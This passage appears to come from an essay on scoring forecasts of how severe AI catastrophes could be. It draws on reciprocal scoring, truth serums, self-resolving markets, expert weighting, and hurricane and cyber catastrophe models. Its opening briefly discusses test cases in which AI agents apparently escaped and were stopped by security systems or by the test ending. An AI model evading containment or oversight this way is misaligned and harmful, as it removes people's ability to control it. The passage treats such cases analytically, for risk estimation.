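The last question matters most for a downward counterfactual. If a security system stopped the agent, the analyst can estimate how often such systems fail. If the agent stopped only because the test happened to end, that was luck, and the next test might last longer.

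Without these answers, a calculation like the NRC's would be mostly guesswork. If an analyst gives each of the five cases a 1 in 1,000 chance of having led to a loss of at least $1 billion, the sum is 0.005. With a chance of 1 in 100,000, it is 0.00005. The NRC can narrow such a range because it has decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that modern AI systems are hard to break down into parts with known failure rates, and that they may fail in new ways. They recommend estimating likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude. That seems right for these cases, although the two guesses above would still be two bands apart.

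### Why near misses can mislead

People tend to find near misses reassuring. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a troubled space mission. People rated a manager whose mission was saved by luck about as highly as one whose mission went smoothly, and higher than one who made the same decisions but whose mission failed. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk with a Mars rover. In later work with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people take more risks after a near miss they see as a disaster avoided, but become more careful after one they see as a disaster that almost happened.

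A near miss can justify some reassurance. Suppose a security system's failure rate is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. If the system stops an escaped agent once, the odds that it has the lower failure rate become 9 to 5, and its expected failure rate falls from 30% to about 24%. But the agent also got past the earlier barriers, so the estimated overall risk may still rise. If the agent stopped only because time ran out, the near miss provides no evidence that the security system works.

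In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. If that ratio were fixed, a forecaster could estimate the number of major injuries by counting the less serious accidents. This assumes that conditional severity, or how severe accidents tend to be when they happen, never changes.

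That assumption can hold for a single mechanism, as it did for the epidemics that Marani and colleagues studied. It often fails when small and large accidents have different causes. Preventing slips and falls, for example, does little to prevent an explosion. BP's refinery in Texas City had an improving record on personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.

The NRC's early figures are also hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio of precursors to accidents. Analysts found 169 precursors in the eleven years to 1979 and 58 in the next two, so precursors didn't become rarer, but the estimated rate of core damage fell by a factor of 14 because the later events were further from becoming accidents. Similarly, a fall in embarrassing chatbot errors would be weak evidence about the risk of a major AI cyberattack.

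Selective reporting distorts the record further. Anthropic found its cases by reviewing its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. Companies that don't do such reviews will have fewer cases on record, and fear of liability gives any company a reason not to publish what it finds.

If larger losses are more likely to become public, reporting also makes the tail look heavier than it is. Suppose losses follow a power law with a tail exponent α of 1, and a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to enter the database. The recorded losses then have an exponent of about 0.7, up to the size at which nearly all losses become public. A forecaster who fitted a curve to the database would put the chance that a loss exceeds 100 times the threshold at 4% instead of 1%. More data of the same kind would not correct this error, but would make the forecaster more confident in the wrong exponent.

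## Scoring forecasters when no outcome will come

Organisers may never have an outcome against which to score a forecast of how many people an AI catastrophe would kill, and near misses don't provide one. Organisers who still want to reward careful work can compare forecasters' answers with one another, or test forecasters on other questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn.

### Predicting another group's median

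Under reciprocal scoring, organisers split skilled forecasters into two teams and pay each person for predicting the other team's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, used a payment that falls with the squared distance:

payment = a − b(f − m)²

Here f is her forecast, m is the other team's median, and the organisers choose a and b. Suppose the maximum is $100, the other team's median is 2 million deaths, and the penalty is $10 times the squared distance between the forecast and that median, in millions of deaths. A forecast of 3 million earns $90, and a forecast of 5 million earns $10.

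This formula doesn't include the actual death toll, so it isn't obvious why a forecaster would try to estimate it. Karger and colleagues explain with an example. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers wins if everybody gives it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

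This works only if each modeller expects the others to reach the same answer, a condition Karger and colleagues call a common prior. That is plausible for next month's oil price but much less so for AI catastrophes, since the experts and superforecasters of 2022 still disagreed after months of debate.

A forecaster may also know something that the other team doesn't, and she then scores best by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams seldom miss anything. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But one person who finds the article moves the team's median only if she convinces many of her teammates, and they are easier to convince of a fact than of an unusual judgement about how bad a disaster could get.

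### What the experiments found

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions that would resolve. In June 2021 they asked people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Each person gave five percentiles for each quantity. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups, and 17 superforecasters answered the same questions. In two of the groups, the five best forecasters won $100. One of these groups was scored against the outcomes and the other against the superforecasters' answers. The third group, the control, had a lottery instead. The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

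| Group | People | Error of the 50th percentile | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reward for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reward for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the 50th percentile, the reciprocal group was as accurate as the group judged against outcomes, and both were more accurate than the control group. On all five percentiles, the reciprocal group was slightly less accurate than the group judged against outcomes (p = 0.03), which looks like a problem for forecasting tails.

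However, the five-percentile measure isn't a proper score. It adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, so a forecaster does best by giving the same number five times. In an example from the paper, a forecaster gives percentiles of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees for the temperature in New York, which turns out to be 75. Her error is 1,125, but it would have been 125 if she had answered 80 degrees five times. The group judged against outcomes may therefore have looked better partly because it gave narrower ranges. The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder on short-range questions, but it can't show whether the method helps or harms forecasts of extremes.

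In the second study, conducted in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records predicted American Covid-19 deaths for 2020 and 2021, both as things stood and under 13 policies or bundles of policies. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The correlation was lower away from the middle of the distribution, at 0.60 for the 25th percentile and 0.74 for the 75th.

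The pooled forecasts of the death toll were too low. For 2020, the median was 280,000, but the actual figure was just under 379,000, close to the forecasters' 75th percentile. For 2021, the median was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

The organisers of the 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions that run past 2030. Participants gave their own probabilities and, separately, predicted what others would say. This leaves people free to state what they believe, but pays them only for predicting other people's answers. In a plan from earlier that year, Karger and colleagues had suggested pairing every question that would take a long time to resolve with a prediction of other forecasters' answers, which organisers could score within days.

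Within both groups, participants who predicted others' answers more accurately tended to give lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This pattern could arise because people often assume that others think as they do. Someone who assumes this will predict the median well if her own view is close to it and badly if her view is far above it, whichever view is right. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that the better judges were less worried. Accuracy on the questions that have resolved so far is almost uncorrelated with the probabilities participants gave.

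### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, rewards honesty without favouring the majority. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of people will choose each answer. Someone who picks answer k receives

ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)

where xₖ is the share of respondents who chose k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is her own prediction for answer j. The first term rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second is a penalty for predicting the shares badly, and is zero if she gets them exactly right.

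For example, suppose 30% of respondents say yes and 70% say no to the question "If an AI catastrophe kills 10% of humanity, will it probably kill 95%?" The geometric means of their predictions for these shares are 20% and 78%, which needn't add up to 100%. On the first term, those who said yes score ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and those who said no score ln(0.70/0.78) = −0.11. On the second term, a respondent who predicted that 25% would say yes loses less than 0.01 points, and one who predicted 5% loses 0.32.

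Respondents can expect to score best by answering honestly because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. People who believe the answer is yes usually expect more yes answers than people who don't, so they expect their true answer to be more common than the average prediction. Prelec's proof assumes a common prior, a large number of respondents, and opinions that are independent of one another given the true state of the world. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which the method made online survey answers more honest.

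Panels on AI risk are often small, so a lone respondent can raise her score by giving an extreme answer she doesn't believe. If people predict on average that 2% of a panel will choose "over a billion deaths", and one person out of 25 chooses it, the share is 4% and she scores ln 2 = 0.69, more than the yes answer scored above. If organisers left her own answer out of the count, the share would be zero and her penalty infinite, even if she believed her answer.

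### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that needs no outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and report a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then takes the place of the truth, and an earlier trader who moved the probability from p to q receives

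r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

where r is the last forecast. If she moves the probability from 10% to 20% and the market ends at 30%, she earns 0.13. If it ends at 10%, she loses 0.04.

The last few traders get a flat fee instead of a score, because someone close to the end could profit by misleading whoever comes next. In an example from the paper, the market starts at 50%, and the first trader's private information will lead her to believe either 49% or 99%. The second trader knows almost nothing and will copy her. If she believes 49% and says so, she scores −0.69. If she lies and says 99%, she scores −0.055, because agreement between two confident forecasts scores higher than agreement between two uncertain ones. With enough independently informed traders after her, the lie would be corrected before the market closed. If the flat fee goes to the last 10 traders and the market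 has a 2% chance of closing after each report, each trader has about an 18% chance of getting the fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. If all the traders repeat the same number instead, nearly all of them earn nothing, so they have little reason to settle for that. The proof rests mainly on two assumptions:

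- Common prior: before seeing any private information, all traders agree on how likely the outcome is and on how likely each piece of information would be if the outcome were yes or no.
- Conditional independence: once the true answer is fixed, one trader's information provides no further clue to another's.

Neither holds well in debates about AI risk. Worried and sceptical forecasters disagree from the start about what an event would mean, and many of them have read the same few papers. Suppose ten traders have all read one report that should double the odds of a disaster. Starting from 2%, the market should rise to about 4%. If each trader mistakes the others' forecasts for independent evidence and doubles the odds again, the market ends at 95%, and every trader not paid the flat fee makes a profit.

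Srinivasan and colleagues point out that ordinary prediction markets also need conditional independence to guarantee honesty. But in an ordinary market, those ten traders would eventually lose money on their mistake.

The design covers yes/no questions. A question about size would need a separate market for each range of losses, and Srinivasan and colleagues warn that with heavy-tailed outcomes the tail probabilities may be hard to elicit, with potentially catastrophic consequences. One reason is the payment formula. A trader who corrects a probability from 10% to 50% earns 0.51 if it stays there, but only 0.0014 for correcting a tail probability from 0.01% to 0.1% if it stays there, although she has raised the estimate tenfold. They also note that their guarantees can become much harder to meet at probabilities very close to 0 or 1, and add that there is little practical need for forecasts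 in that range, but it is where forecasts of severity are needed most.

They call the experimental record of such methods limited and mixed, and their own market still needed testing.

### Weighting experts by seed questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, scores experts on other questions in the same field instead of the unanswerable forecast. In his "classical model", experts answer about ten seed questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Their scores determine how much weight each expert gets in the panel's combined forecast. Cooke assumes that performance on the seed questions carries over to the questions that can't be scored.

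For every quantity, an expert gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. If she is well calibrated, 5% of true values should fall below the first, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the last. With N seed questions, let sᵢ be the share of true values that fell in range i and pᵢ the share that should have. Her weight is proportional to

w = C × I if C is at least a chosen cut-off, and 0 otherwise

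The calibration score C is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert being scored. It is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ). The information score I measures how narrow the scored expert's ranges are compared with a flat distribution over all plausible values.

Two invented experts answer ten questions each. "Low" means below the 5th percentile and "high" means above the 95th.

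| | Low / middle / middle / high | C | I | C × I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 / 4 / 4 / 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Expert 2 | 0 / 3 / 3 / 4 | 0.008 | 2.0 | 0.016 |

Expert 2 is twice as informative, but four of the ten true values were above her 95th percentile. She gets 2% of the total weight, or none if the cut-off is 0.05.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. The true answers to the main questions were rarely available, so they calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest. Panels using these weights scored higher on calibration multiplied by information than panels with equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,000.

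The gain came from narrower ranges, though. The weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. That may be a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but it is a worse one for forecasts of severity, because a range that is too narrow can leave out the disaster.

### Seed questions about size

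Most easy seed questions, such as how many AI incidents a database will record next year, test judgement about frequency. To test judgement about severity, a question should take the event as given and ask how large it was or will be. For example:

- An attack on a logistics company cost at least $100 million. What was the final loss?
- A chemical plant leaked, and the expert sees only what officials knew on the first day. How many people died?
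- Of the next 20 software flaws that criminals exploit at more than 50 companies, how many companies will the worst one affect?

The past events should be obscure, or the experts will remember them. Organisers can deliberately include many very large events, as long as each question states the threshold that the event passed. An expert then gains nothing by exaggerating, for the same reason as with other conditional forecasts. The answers should also be on a logarithmic scale, so that one huge loss doesn't determine how narrow everyone's ranges look.

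Ten questions are too few to test the upper tail. If true values exceed an expert's 95th percentile twice as often as they should, she has a 35% chance of no such misses in ten questions. With fifty questions, that chance falls to about 0.5%. Fifty is a lot to ask of busy people, but the questions can be short.

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review ways to identify skilled forecasters when organisers can't wait for a long track record. Besides accuracy, they consider how people behave while forecasting and how their judgements compare with other people's. These signals could supplement seed questions, but someone would first have to check that they predict how accurately people forecast the size of a harm.

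Seed questions can't go beyond the range of past events. An expert's good record on cyber losses is a reason to trust her view of a $10 billion attack, and perhaps a $100 billion one, but it gives little reason to trust her view of how many people an AI system that escaped human control would kill. An organiser should therefore calculate separate weights for each kind of harm, and acknowledge that there may be no suitable seed questions for loss of control.

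### Agreeing on the wrong size

Critics of scores based on other people's judgements object that they reward predicting the consensus. Forecasters could all underestimate a disaster by a factor of ten and still be paid. The Covid-19 study comes close to demonstrating this. Deaths in 2021 were far above the forecast, but that didn't reduce anyone's reciprocal bonus, and anyone who had predicted 317,000 would probably have lost money for it. Ordinary scoring might not have produced better forecasts, since the forecasters were writing before the first vaccine results and the later variants, but it would have recorded the mistake.

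Dissenters also have a reason to move towards the others. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, a forecaster cares both about the truth and about the prize, and her best report is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects others to say. The model makes honesty optimal by assuming that she has no reason to expect others to differ from her. Suppose she does: she expects 1 million deaths, thinks the others will say 200,000, and gives the prize nine times as much weight as the truth. Her best report is then

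0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 200,000 = 280,000

In an anonymous survey after the Covid-19 study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. That is reassuring for a question on which the forecasters broadly agreed, but someone with an unusual view of the tail would be much more tempted to misreport it.

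Karger and colleagues concede in the 2022 plan that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions", and they call such measures a silver standard, to be trusted only where they prove useful. To test the measures, they would score forecasts both by agreement and by outcome on questions that do resolve. This is a sensible check, and it could cover severity if the questions were about the size of harms, but it can't detect an error that appears only in disasters larger than any so far.

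Prelec and his colleagues propose a more ambitious method, which picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to get it wrong, so "no" is more popular than predicted, and the method correctly picks it over the majority's answer. This works only when a minority knows something and the majority doesn't realise that minority exists. In the AI debate, each side already knows well what the other thinks, and if both correctly predict the share giving each answer, no answer will be more popular than predicted.

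A third reply is to settle the market on evidence instead of opinion. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) let traders submit evidence along with their forecasts. Once enough evidence has accumulated, the market picks an answer at random, with better odds for answers that more of the evidence supports. Their main example is which of several language models is best at a task, where each piece of evidence is a test question that a model gets right or wrong. It is hard to see what would count as one piece of evidence that an AI disaster would kill a million people rather than a thousand. The rule also counts pieces of evidence regardless of their strength, so ten weak arguments for the lower figure would outweigh one strong argument for the higher one.

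None of these replies lets an organiser penalise an error about the far tail that forecasters share. Reciprocal scoring is still worth paying for if the aim is to get people to put effort into their forecasts, but publishing the scores as measures of accuracy would be misleading.

### When readers mistake a prediction of opinions for a probability

Even a well-scored prediction of other people's views can mislead readers. LEAP's organisers asked experts what share of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 to describe AI progress. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, but the forecasts can be scored against the panel's choices. The average expert predicted 23%, which the organisers first published as the chance of rapid progress. They later corrected the error.

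The organisers score the answers by squared error, so a panelist does best to report the share she expects on average. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Her best answer is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10% = 28%

Under the same assumptions, an answer of 23% would mean that she gives rapid progress only a 16% chance. At least one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misread the question, and others probably misread it too. The new wording describes the question correctly, but readers still can't tell which question each person answered.

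The same format would be even harder to interpret for severity, because the share of a panel that will call a future AI accident "catastrophic" depends on whether an accident happens, how large it is and how people use the word. Organisers would do better to ask each panelist for her own exceedance curve and, separately, her prediction of the panel's median.

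## What catastrophe insurance and bank capital rules teach

Insurers have long had to estimate the risk of disasters that nobody has seen. Since the late 1980s they have increasingly used catastrophe models, which simulate a disaster and calculate its cost from parts that engineers and weather scientists can check separately. Banks later tried to estimate their own rare losses from fraud, lawsuits and computer failures, but they had much less success, and their regulators eventually abandoned the attempt.

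### From simulated storms to an exceedance curve

A hurricane model works in five steps.

1. Event set. The modeller simulates thousands of storms and gives each an annual rate. Together they resemble the historical record, but they include storms that have never happened.
2. Hazard. For each storm, the model calculates the wind speed at every location.
3. Exposure. The insurer supplies a list of its buildings, with their locations, values and types of construction.
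4. Vulnerability. A damage function converts wind speed into the share of a building's value that is lost. Wooden houses, brick houses and mobile homes each have their own.
5. Loss. The model multiplies each building's value by its damage share, applies the terms of the insurance policies and adds up the results.

An invented coast with two towns shows how this produces severity. Northport has $10 billion of insured buildings and Southport has $20 billion. Winds of 60 mph do no damage, while winds of 80 mph destroy 1% of a town's insured value, 100 mph 4%, 120 mph 15% and 140 mph 40%. The event set has five storms.

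| Storm | Rate per year | Wind in Northport | Wind in Southport | Loss | Chance of at least this loss in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 80 mph | 60 mph | $0.1 billion | 16.1% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 80 mph | 100 mph | $0.9 billion | 7.2% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 120 mph | 80 mph | $1.7 billion | 3.4% |
| 4 | 0.01 | 140 mph | 100 mph | $4.8 billion | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.005 | 100 mph | 140 mph | $8.4 billion | 0.5% |

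The last column is the exceedance curve. For each storm, the modeller adds its rate to the rates of all the costlier ones and converts the sum into a probability. For example, storms 4 and 5 have a combined rate of 0.015 a year, so the chance of losing at least $4.8 billion in a year is 1 − e^(−0.015), or 1.5%.

The model keeps likelihood and severity separate. Storms arrive at a rate of 0.175 a year and cost $0.97 billion on average, so the expected loss is $170 million a year. Each storm that arrives has an 8.6% chance of costing at least $4.8 billion. Storms 4 and 5 are the same hurricane on two tracks, and the cost nearly doubles when the strongest winds hit the larger town.

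### What ordinary storms can test

A hurricane adds only one point to the record of hurricane losses, but it provides thousands of observations for estimating the damage function, because analysts can compare each house's repair bill with the wind speed there. Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, destroyed more than 63,500 houses and damaged more than 101,000 others, according to Business Insurance. Modellers can also check simulated wind fields against weather station readings from any storm, including weak ones, and engineers can test roofs in a laboratory. Modellers can therefore learn a great deal about severity without waiting for a major catastrophe.

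Those thousands of houses aren't independent tests, though. If the analyst overestimates the wind over a whole suburb by 10 mph, every house in it will seem sturdier than it is.

Other parts of the model remain almost untested, such as its estimate of damage from winds that hardly ever occur. If 140 mph winds really destroy 60% of a town's value rather than the 40% the model assumes, Storm 5 would cost $12.4 billion instead of $8.4 billion. The first three storms would still cost exactly what the model predicted, so decades of good results on ordinary storms would not reveal the error.

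The rate of the worst storms is also uncertain. Florida's official reference record covers 125 years and includes three landfalls by Category 5 hurricanes, the highest class. If such storms arrive independently, three landfalls are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one every 14 years to one every 200 years.

Some costs also appear only when damage is widespread. After a great storm, builders are scarce and their prices rise, an effect modellers call demand surge. Models can include demand surge, but modellers can't learn from a few damaged streets what builders will charge when 100,000 houses need repairs at once.

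### Hurricane Andrew and the trouble with past claims

Before Hurricane Andrew, many insurers relied mainly on their past claims, actuarial projections and judgement. These methods seemed adequate when Hurricane Hugo struck in 1989, since the early industry estimate of $3.9 billion was close to the final one of $4.2 billion, according to slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2019). But Hugo came ashore near Charleston, a much smaller city than Miami, and Insurance & Technology reports that its modest cost gave insurers a false sense of security about the coast. Verisk, the catastrophe modelling company, notes that no major hurricane had hit Florida for 17 years before Andrew. The claims record therefore contained few severe storms, and none that had hit the houses built in Florida during those years.

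Karen Clark founded a catastrophe modelling firm, Applied Insurance Research (AIR), in 1987. She told Business Insurance that before Hurricane Andrew, people thought the worst case was about $7 billion. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) recounts that within hours of Andrew's landfall, her firm estimated that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, while the industry expected a mid-single-digit number of billions. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London didn't believe her, and she recalls in Insurance Post that one of them asked, "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base, how much can it be?" The final figure was about $15.5 billion, and 11 insurers became insolvent.

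This success is limited evidence that the estimate was accurate, because it involved only one storm and an estimate that losses "could exceed" $13 billion has no upper limit. It would also have looked right if the storm had cost $40 billion. But Andrew is strong evidence against the old method. The storm cost more than twice the supposed worst case, and it would have cost much more if it had hit Miami directly instead of striking south of the city.

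Unlike a list of old claims, a model can also account for growth. A modeller only has to replace the list of buildings and run the same storm again. In Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017), Clark estimated that Hurricane Andrew would by then cost insurers about $50 billion, mostly because property values had risen.

### What Florida requires of a model

Insurers wanted to use the new models to justify their prices, but the private firms that owned the models kept their workings secret. According to slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2016), this made the models controversial, and Florida's legislature responded in 1995 by creating an expert commission to judge them. An insurer that uses an approved model to set its rates may not adjust the results.

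The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) contains the current rules, which are 38 standards in six groups: general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computing. The Commission revises them every odd-numbered year. It votes on each standard separately, and a model that fails any one is not acceptable, although its makers can appeal.

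The requirements that matter most for severity are these:

- Past storms. The model must reproduce known losses without bias, using claims from more than two insurers. The storms must include Irma (2017), Michael (2018) and Ian (2022), plus Helene and Milton (both 2024) as far as data are available.
- Damage functions. Modellers must base them on insurance claims and engineering analysis, supported by laboratory tests, field tests or inspections after storms.
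- Disclosure. The modeller must list every change since the last approved version and show how much the changes to each component alter the average annual loss.
- Common inputs. Every modeller must calculate the damage to four specified types of building in 96 postal areas, using wind speeds that the Commission supplies.
- Sensitivity. Modellers must vary all the inputs at the same time, because varying them one by one misses their interactions.

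A team of outside experts also visits each company to inspect material the company considers a trade secret. The Commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025) covers a visit to Verisk that took four days in March 2025 and one in April. The newest standards require companies to document how they use AI to build their models.

The common inputs are a particularly good idea. If two models give different losses for the same building in the same wind, the difference must come from their damage functions, not from their assumptions about how often hurricanes occur.

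The Commission is open about the main limit of its approval. It defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and explains that accuracy can't necessarily mean matching known facts exactly. Modellers must report losses that have a one in 10,000 chance of occurring in a given year, but a 125-year record is too short to confirm them. The standards also require enough simulated storms to keep the random error in each county's average loss below 2.5%. Modellers can easily achieve this with more computing, but it doesn't correct a wrong storm rate or damage function.

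An approved hurricane model also leaves out direct flood damage, including damage from storm surge. The Commission reviews flood models separately. Someone who treated the hurricane model's figure as the full cost of a storm could therefore be badly wrong, even if the model were perfect. Expert review also depends on filling the Commission's seats, and in November 2025 five of the 12 were vacant, including those for meteorology and statistics.

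Approval also doesn't settle which model is right. *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield, 2025) uses loss projections from seven approved models to study how uncertainty about the model affects the price of insurance. *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017) uses Florida to question the belief that science can supply one true measure of risk and that this measure should dictate prices. *Catastrophe Models* proposes a more practical test, in which a model has skill only if it predicts better than a simple benchmark of past losses adjusted for changes in society since then. This seems a sensible minimum, and forecasters of AI harms should have to meet it too where past losses exist.

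### How the estimates compared with the bills

Modellers usually publish an estimate of insured losses within days of a hurricane, and the claims arrive over the following months and years. The table compares some early estimates with later figures.

| Storm | Early estimate | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hugo, 1989 | $3.9 billion (industry) | $4.2 billion |
| Andrew, 1992 | $7.3 billion (industry) | $15.5 billion |
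| Andrew, 1992 | Over $13 billion (AIR) | $15.5 billion |
| Irma, 2017 | $20 billion to $40 billion (AIR) | About $30 billion, including the Caribbean |

Hurricane Irma shows why an evaluator must fix the settlement date in advance. Carrier Management (2017) reports that AIR narrowed its range of estimated losses to between $25 billion and $35 billion five days after landfall. In early October, about a month after the storm, Florida's insurance department had counted only $4.6 billion in claims. Many claims had yet to arrive, and the original range turned out to be about right, but the article treated the gap as evidence that the models had become less precise.

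Guy Carpenter's *Do Real-Time Event Loss Estimates Inform Model Fitness?* (2019) observes that early estimates of losses from catastrophes around the world have more often been too low than too high. A study by the reinsurance broker JLT Re found the same for major hurricanes from 2004 to 2017, except those in 2017. Artemis reports that the ranges did not always narrow as more information came in. According to Intelligent Insurer's *The accuracy of risk models is assessed in new JLT Re report* (2018), the estimates were good for conventional hurricanes but worse for more severe or unusual ones.

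Some of this underestimation may come from the choice of storms. JLT Re examined significant hurricanes, and a storm is more likely to count as significant if it cost more than expected. Even unbiased estimates would look too low in such a sample, just as an honest forecaster looks too cautious when people check forecasts only after disasters. A fairer comparison would include every storm for which a modeller issued an estimate. But selection can't easily explain why unusual storms were harder to estimate. Actuarial Post's *Performance of industry loss estimates under the microscope* suggests a more worrying reason, which is that these storms had consequences the models often did not include.

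These comparisons test only part of a model. Modellers publish their estimates after a storm has happened, when they know its track, so the comparisons can't test how often the modellers expected such a storm. A second article by Guy Carpenter (2019) adds that modellers tailor the wind field of a real storm but generate those of simulated storms by a standard procedure. An error in the wind field of a real storm therefore needn't be present in those of simulated storms, or the reverse.

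Forecasts of total losses over a whole period test the assumed event rate, but slowly. After the bad seasons of 2004 and 2005, three firms introduced models with a higher hurricane rate for the near future than the long-run average. PropertyCasualty360 (2008) reports that losses then came to $13.3 billion, far below all three forecasts and less than half the long-run average of $30 billion for such a period. Even so, a few quiet seasons are only weak evidence about the rate.

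### A loss outside the models

The 2011 floods in Thailand cost insurers about $15 billion, roughly as much as Hurricane Andrew in 1992 dollars. They covered several industrial estates north of Bangkok, where many Japanese manufacturers had factories, and disrupted the world's supply of hard drives. The leading modelling firms had no flood model for Thailand, so many insurers in effect predicted no loss.

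Scoring the existing models would not have revealed this risk, because a modeller with perfect wind fields for Florida and perfect earthquake damage functions for California would still have missed it. Insurers also didn't know how much insured property stood on the same flood plain, or how many companies elsewhere depended on that property. The usual remedy is to list the places and hazards that the models leave out and set aside a separate amount for them. This relies on judgement, but it is better than treating the omitted losses as zero.

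### The CrowdStrike outage

Cyber insurers had their own test on July 19, 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

Early estimates of the insured loss included $300 million to $1 billion from Guy Carpenter, $400 million to $1.5 billion from the modelling firm CyberCube, and $540 million to $1.08 billion from the insurer Parametrix. The overlap between the three ranges is encouraging, but they covered somewhat different losses, since Parametrix counted only the largest American companies and left out Microsoft. The estimates would also need to be compared with settled claims to show whether they were accurate.

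The outage was a good test of exposure, because a modeller needed to know which companies used CrowdStrike's software, how much they earned in an hour and what their policies covered. Many cyber policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period, often of eight hours or more, so an airline that took three days to recover could claim for most of its loss, while a shop that was running again within a few hours could claim nothing. Parametrix put the companies' own losses at $5.4 billion, five to ten times the insured amount. Estimates of harm to society based on insurance figures need to allow for that difference.

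The CrowdStrike outage was a weak test of how severe a cyberattack could be, because CrowdStrike wanted its customers to recover and told them how. An attacker with the same access could have erased data, kept changing the malicious software and timed the attack to do the most damage. A model could predict the outage almost perfectly and still underestimate such an attack by a factor of a hundred.

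### Pricing an attack that never happened

The US government backs insurers against very large terrorism losses and collects data from them each year. In 2024 it asked larger insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers in a particular attack. In the scenario, which Carpenter and colleagues reproduce, a car bomb with 100 pounds of explosive goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The scenario also specifies the wind speed and direction, and the contamination drifts about 10 kilometres to the north-east.

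The question leaves out how likely the attack is, so it isolates severity. The government also specified the bomb and the weather, but insurers could still differ in how much property they insured in the area and how much damage they expected to it.

An analyst comparing insurers' forecasts needs both the expected loss and the value of the property insured. In a hypothetical case, Insurer A covers $2 billion of property in the affected zone and expects to lose $400 million, while Insurer B covers $500 million and expects to lose $250 million. A's expected loss is larger, but it is only 20% of the insured value, compared with 50% for B. If their buildings are similar, B's model is much more pessimistic. The simplest way to check whether the models differ is to give both insurers the same list of buildings, as Florida does with its test houses.

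An exercise like this reveals disagreement, but it can't show who is right and would miss a mistake that everyone shares. It also asks for a single figure, though adding a 5th and a 95th percentile would take little extra work. Still, to answer such a detailed scenario, an insurer has to find out what it covers near that street corner, which is useful even if no attack on Atlanta ever happens.

### A one-in-a-thousand-year loss from five years of data

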